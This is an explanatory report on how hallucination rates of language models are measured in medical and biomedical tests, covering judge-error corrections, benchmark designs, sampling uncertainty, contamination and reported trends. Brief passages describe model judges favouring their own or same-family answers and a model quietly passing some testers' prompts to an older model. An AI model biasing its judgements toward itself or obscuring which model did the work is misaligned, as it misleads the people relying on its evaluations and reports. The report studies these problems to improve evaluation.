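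GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.40 when Iqbal and colleagues tested it on statements from medical answers, but this may not mean that natural errors are harder to detect than planted ones. Only 13.6% of the statements were false, and F1 falls when errors are rare because false alarms make up more of what the judge flags. If half the answers in MedHallu were wrong, GPT-4o's scores there imply that it caught about 75% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 29% of the correct answers. A judge with those rates would have an F1 of about 0.42 on a set with 13.6% errors, so nearly all of the difference between the two results could come from how common the errors were. A better test would run the same judges on equal numbers of planted errors and errors that experts had found in ordinary answers.

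### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 80 false claims and 45 correct ones. The measured error rate is then 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%, and more than a third of the flagged claims are correct.

For a true error rate $r$, this judge will on average report a rate of

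$$m = 0.80\,r + 0.05\,(1-r) = 0.05 + 0.75\,r .$$

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

The judge's false alarms and missed errors cancel out when a model's true error rate is 20%. The judge overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.5. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the claims it flags. If a model's true error rate is 2%, about three quarters of the flagged claims will be correct.

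To correct the rate, an evaluator can solve the equation for $r$. Let $s$ be the share of errors that the judge catches and $f$ the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags. Then

$$r = \frac{m - f}{s - f},$$

and in the example $r = (0.125 - 0.05)/0.75 = 0.10$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests.

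Experts have to label a sample of claims to estimate $s$ and $f$, and the corrected rate is only as precise as those estimates. If they label 100 correct and 100 false claims in the example, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 4% to 16%. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most claims are correct. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many claims of each kind to label. In this example, the best split of the 200 labels is about 166 correct claims and 34 false ones, which narrows the range to about 5% to 15%.

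The correction can fail badly when evaluators use the same $s$ and $f$ for different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, however, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction and 33 points lower after correction with shared values.

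Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The difference $s - f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Dividing by such a small difference also magnifies any error in the estimates. Another method, which used separately labelled answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting $s - f$ for each model and making weaker claims when it is low.

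Even a good correction only aligns the model judge's results with the labels that experts gave the sample. If those experts share a mistaken belief, the corrected rate will reflect it.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge's accuracy can differ between the models it judges, partly because it may prefer text like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which.

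A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average rank from all judges | Places higher in its own ranking |
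|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but this mostly reflects their quality, since the other judges also tended to rank them first. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the strongest bias toward its own answers, although they were only fourth best.

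The judges showed this preference without seeing the authors' names, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers revealed the names, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference either. Doubling an answer's length was also associated with a gain of 1.31 places.

These rankings were for overall quality, so they don't show that a judge misses false statements in its own answers. The size of the preference also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did but gave them lower scores, probably because it scored all answers strictly. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against physicians' judgements, so it isn't known which judges agreed most with the physicians.

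The preference can extend to other models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models on general prompts, with no judge assessing its own output. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges supported the same answers. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from the judges' own family was more predictable to them, and accounting for that reduced the measured effect by 61%.

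The order of the answers mattered even more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers in a pair, the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time. Evaluators who compare answers in pairs therefore need to run each comparison in both orders.

Self-preference may also have affected the oncology study, because all five models on its panel had written some of the summaries. This could have lowered the 9.6% rate for model summaries but not the rate for human summaries. Style preferences probably affect judgments of short extracted facts less than rankings of whole answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families, but this only reduces the bias if each model still votes on its own answers. Excluding votes from the model family that wrote the answer would remove the bias more directly.

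## What limits the comparison of published hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates for models from 2025 and 2026 range from under 1% to nearly 80%. *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* (AIGazine) gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble everyday ChatGPT conversations. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports 4.2% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The best of six models had a much higher rate, 29.1%, on *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark presented at the AAAI conference. The revised version of *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose models typically hallucinated in about 23% of answers.

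Every row in the table below measures something different.

| Source | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of what | Checked against | Model and year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wysocka and colleagues | Which fungus makes a compound | Anything false | Answers that passed screening | Dataset and experts | GPT-4, 2023 | 45% |
| Münch and colleagues | How much is known about an invented microbe | Any rating other than "NA" | All outcomes | Names known to be invented | 57 models, 2023–2025 | 34% |
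| Lu and colleagues | Dialogues and case reports with planted traps | A failed requirement | All requirements | Requirements checked by physicians | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | 29.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Medical reasoning and retrieval of papers | Answer not free of hallucination | Answers | Benchmark answers | Seven general models, up to 2025 | 23.4% (median) |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Ten references on a topic | Entirely fabricated reference | References | Four sources, by hand | GPT-5.3, 2026 | 27% |
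| Artificial Analysis | Factual questions, no search | Wrong answer | All questions | Answer key | Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | about 12% |
| Forlini | OpenAI's internal test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 4.2% |
| AIGazine | Prompts like everyday chats | Wrong claim | Claims | Model judge with web access | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 2025 | 0.8% |

Changing only the denominator can change a rate severalfold, as with the three rates for GPT-4 on fungal compounds. GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of its claims, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5.5% of responses with seven claims would contain an error, as would about 15% of those with 20 claims.

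OpenAI's own figures for a single model also differ between tests. A 2025 OpenAI chart gives GPT-5 Thinking a hallucination rate of 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. For a later test of the same model, AIGazine reports a lower rate for claims (1.1%) but a higher rate for responses (7.3%).

### Medical conversations with planted traps

Lu and colleagues built their benchmark from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, and from a collection of published patient cases. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to add 14 types of traps, including nonexistent drugs, outdated guidelines and unsafe advice.

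In the conversations, Gemini rewrote earlier messages to lead up to a misleading question. In one, the assistant has already blamed a user's severe chest pain on stress, and the user asks how best to rest. The case reports stayed the same, but Gemini wrote misleading questions about them. One asks for the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour, an index that doesn't exist.

Gemini wrote 20,288 requirements for good answers to 4,695 test items. Two physicians from a group of sixty reviewed each item, and two more reviewed it if the first two disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether each answer met the requirements for its item. The hallucination rate is the share of requirements that a model's answers did not meet.

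| Model | Dialogues | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the others, which imply that about 30% of the requirements come from dialogues. That mix affects the ranking. If dialogues and case reports counted equally, Llama 4 Scout would rank last at about 64%, and Qwen3-235B would be at about 57%.

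An answer can fail a requirement without containing a hallucination. The requirements for the "CRHI" question are to reject the index, avoid inventing values for it and discuss the patient's kidney function. An answer that rejects the index but doesn't discuss kidney function would have a hallucination rate of one third without saying anything false. An answer that accepts the index and makes up a value would fail two requirements for a single mistake.

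Claude 4 Sonnet's 29.1% is the share of requirements it failed, not the share of answers with a problem. Each item has about four requirements, so the share of answers with at least one failure would be about 29% if the failures were concentrated in the same answers and about 77% if they were spread independently.

In the study by Lu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on traps it had written, and DeepSeek-R1 judged its own answers. Gemini did best on the case reports, possibly because it recognised its own inventions or because it is good at reading long documents. Physicians checked the test items, but Lu and colleagues do not report comparing DeepSeek-R1's verdicts with those of physicians.

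Their rates describe how models respond to misleading material, but most health questions don't contain any. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* is a leaderboard for another test based on HealthBench, apparently without planted traps. It gives GPT-5.2-High a "refuted rate" of 2.37% and Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model, 2.45%. Adding the leaderboard's "uncertain rate" reverses their order, with 5.15% for GPT-5.2-High and 4.52% for Baichuan-M3-235B.

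### Whether the remaining errors are failures of reasoning

Kim and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

The seven tasks in the study's first version come from the Med-HALT benchmark, and the revised version probably uses the same ones. Three test reasoning by asking a model to judge whether a suggested answer is correct, notice that none of the options is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test memory by asking for a PubMed link or identifier given a title or abstract, or for a title given an identifier or link.

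The first version gave 1 point for each correct answer on these tasks and deducted 0.25 for each wrong one, so a blind guess among four options still earned about 0.06 points on average.

The gap between general and medical models is consistent, since the reported test statistic means that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. The paper's effect size, −0.64, doesn't match this, as it would correspond to about 23 pairings. The gap doesn't show that medical training makes models worse, because the medical models in the first version were small ones built on Meta's original Llama, while the general models included some of the best available. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the model it was built from.

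Kim and colleagues report that physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. They conclude that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge, not from narrow medical training.

Some of their results support this. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step, its share of hallucination-free answers rose from 87.6% to over 97%, so at least three quarters of its failures disappeared. The model must have had most of the knowledge it needed for those questions.

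The 64–72% figure depends heavily on which answers the physicians read. In the first version, seven annotators reviewed answers about 20 published hospital cases. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The case report supplied most of the facts, so a gap in knowledge was unlikely to cause an error, and asking models to order events will naturally produce errors in temporal reasoning.

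The choice of tasks can greatly change the share of a model's errors that are reasoning errors. For example, a hypothetical model might reason wrongly on 10% of questions about cases and lack the needed fact for 30% of questions about rare compounds. In a test with 900 case questions and 100 compound questions, it would make 90 reasoning errors and 30 knowledge errors, so 75% of its errors would be reasoning errors. If the numbers of questions were reversed, that share would be under 4%.

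The categories are also uncertain. The first version describes ordering events and reading laboratory results as tasks that need "precise factual recall and temporal integration", and concludes that models struggle to extract facts from clinical text. The same mistake could count as a failure of extraction or of reasoning. One model left a patient's high lactate level out of its answer, and it is hard to tell whether it failed to extract the result or failed to reason about it.

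The finding is plausible for questions about a patient whose details are in the prompt, but it doesn't apply well to a question like which fungus makes chloromonilicin, because step-by-step reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The first version also reports hallucination rates as low as 0.25% for the 20 cases. One bad answer out of 20 would be 5%, so the rate must be calculated over units smaller than an answer.

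### How many questions a rate is based on

A model that answers 8 of 10 questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 80%, but its accuracy on similar questions could be very different. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. For a measured share $\hat p$ from $n$ independent questions, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

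with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 10, this gives about 49% to 94%. A model that is right half the time and one that is almost always right could both plausibly get this score.

Asking about the same few things in many ways helps less than it seems to. GPT-4's 110 answers about fungal compounds, for example, came from eleven prompts for each of ten compounds. If a model doesn't know a compound, it will probably fail most of the prompts about it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between answers about the same compound and $m$ the number of answers per compound. The 110 answers are then worth

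$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between answers about one compound | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval for GPT-4's 43.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 35% to 53% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 24% to 65% |
| 1 | 10 | 19% to 72% |

The true correlation is unknown but unlikely to be zero. The intervals describe how well GPT-4 would do on other compounds of the same kind. Few people are interested only in these ten compounds, but those who are can treat the extra prompts as useful evidence.

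The small number of independent cases limits the precision of many published hallucination rates. Omar and colleagues wrote a short and a long version of each of their 300 patient cases, with the same medical content, so the two versions don't count as two independent cases. In the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, only 96 of the 4,695 items contain a trap about outdated knowledge. If a model failed half of these, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 40% to 60%, yet Lu and colleagues single out outdated knowledge as a weakness of particular models.

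Adding reviewers doesn't make up for having few questions. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) had 16 experts mark five models from August 2024 on ten questions about extracting compounds from agricultural by-products. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.41 out of 10 and Gemini 7.73, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$).

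GPT-4o averaged 7.60, 0.13 points behind Gemini. It did very badly on one question, which asked for a specific case, because it summarised the literature instead. With ten questions, a loss of 1.3 points on one of them would account for the whole gap. The experts all read the same ten answers from each model, so adding more experts would not show how the models would do on other questions.

### Prompts, settings and repeated runs

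The same model can get different scores on the same questions when the prompt changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell from 12.4% to under 3% when Kim and colleagues changed only the prompt, so a comparison between two models can depend on whether both received the better prompt.

The published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra changed within hours of its launch on September 3, 2026. According to Forlini, OpenAI's launch post first listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening, the post listed 2% and 9.4%, and a day later it listed the original figures again.

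OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. A difference of a few points can double or halve an error rate of 4%, though it matters little for a score of 60%. It can also change the apparent improvement between models. Astra's rate was 66% lower than its predecessor's in the original figures and 79% lower in the temporary ones. Both models' rates fell together and then returned exactly to their original values, which suggests that OpenAI switched between two set-ups rather than repeating a noisy test.

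The launch post also reports its scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from several reasoning settings, which favours lucky runs. If a developer runs a test at five settings that perform equally well, and the results vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five will look about 2.3 points better than the true value on average.

Using a model as the judge adds variation to measured hallucination rates. Lu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 as a judge at a temperature of 0.5 and called this deterministic, but verdicts can change between runs at any temperature above zero. Repeating the whole test several times and publishing the spread would show how much of a difference between models is noise.

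Answer length can affect rankings too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports HealthBench scores of 58.4 for GPT-5.5 and 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so OpenAI also publishes scores adjusted for length, and on these Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. Both sets of scores measure the overall quality of health answers, not the hallucination rate.

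### Which questions the testers chose

Models are less accurate on rare entities than on common ones, so testers can raise or lower an error rate by choosing different entities. A model that is 95% accurate on common compounds and 50% accurate on rare ones would score 90.5% on a test where one compound in ten was rare, but 54.5% where nine in ten were. Tests based on ordinary chatbot use will contain few questions about obscure fungi, so a low error rate on such a test is weak evidence that the model would answer a mycologist's questions accurately. Separate results for common and rare entities would be more useful than one average.

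Error rates also depend on who is asking. *Generating Medical Errors*, a Stanford HAI article on an early study of whether models' sources support their medical answers, reports more errors on lay questions than on professional ones. A test made from medical exams could therefore underestimate how often patients get a bad answer.

Some developers choose questions because an older model got them wrong. OpenAI's hallucination test for Astra uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

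This selection also makes a new model look better than the old one. Two equally good models might each get 10% of questions wrong, with their errors independent of each other. A test made only of questions the older model got wrong would then give the older model an error rate of nearly 100% and the newer one about 10%. Astra's improvement may well be real, but a comparison on randomly chosen conversations would be better evidence of its size.

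### Test questions in the training data

A model may have seen a public test during training and learned the answers. If it has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and its real error rate is $e$, the test will measure only

$$e\,(1-c).$$

With 40% of the questions memorised, a real error rate of 20% would appear as 12%.

These tests have had more time to enter the training data of newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2026. By then the fungal compounds had been public for three years, HealthBench had been public for about a year, and Lu and colleagues had published their paper with a link to its data. A low error rate on these tests would therefore be harder to interpret than it was for older models, although these dates don't prove that Anthropic trained on the questions.

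Testers can check whether published questions leaked into a model's training data by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the model's results on the two sets. If the model does much better on the published questions, they were probably in its training data. Difficulty is hard to match, though, so a small difference could arise because the new questions are harder.

A model with web access can also find published answers during the test. Anthropic's system card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, presumably to stop the model from finding pages with the answers.

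### Models with and without search

A model's error rate when it answers from memory can be very different from its rate in a product that searches the web, as GPT-4o's results on gene identifiers showed. The size of the effect varies between models. In the first version of their study, Kim and colleagues found that search helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking noticeably but helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less.

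Models also make fewer errors when the prompt contains the facts. Respan reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% in summaries of clinical encounters, measured with a framework called CREOLA. However, 44% of those hallucinations were of major severity.

The model under test sometimes doesn't write all the answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A biomedical error rate for Claude Fable 5 could therefore combine the errors of two models.

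### How far error rates have fallen

OpenAI has published the most figures on changes over time, and they all show large improvements.

| Comparison | Questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking | Everyday ChatGPT use, with browsing | Wrong claims fell from 12.9% to 4.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
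| Two months of ChatGPT use | Health | 71% fall in the rate of responses flagged for a possible factual error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | Hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% |

The 52.5% figure is from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which records OpenAI's statements, and the 71% figure is from OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Both are relative changes, so they don't give the underlying rates. A 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%, which would leave a patient with very different risks.

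Multiplying the improvements together would not give the total fall in errors since GPT-4o, because the questions and the ways of counting differ. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's models make far fewer factual errors in ordinary conversations than they did in 2024, probably including those about health.

Progress is more uneven when models have to answer from memory. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its score after deducting errors is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test but only 15th by hallucination rate.

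No published test appears to measure how often the GPT-6 family, the Claude 5 family or Gemini 4 writes a false definition of a compound, disease or microbe. There also appears to be no published test that asks these models to state what produces, causes or treats what and then checks each relation. OpenAI's system card for Astra uses HealthBench and the conversations with reported errors. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models lists HealthBench and tests of bioinformatics, protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols. Okonkwo and colleagues' questions for Claude Fable 5 are the closest to such a test, but they covered medical exams and diagnoses, and the model refused many of them.

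Anyone who repeats the fungal compound experiment on the current Claude models will face the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Fable, still has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model. Researchers could better measure what the model knows by testing Mythos, but testing Fable would show what most users receive.
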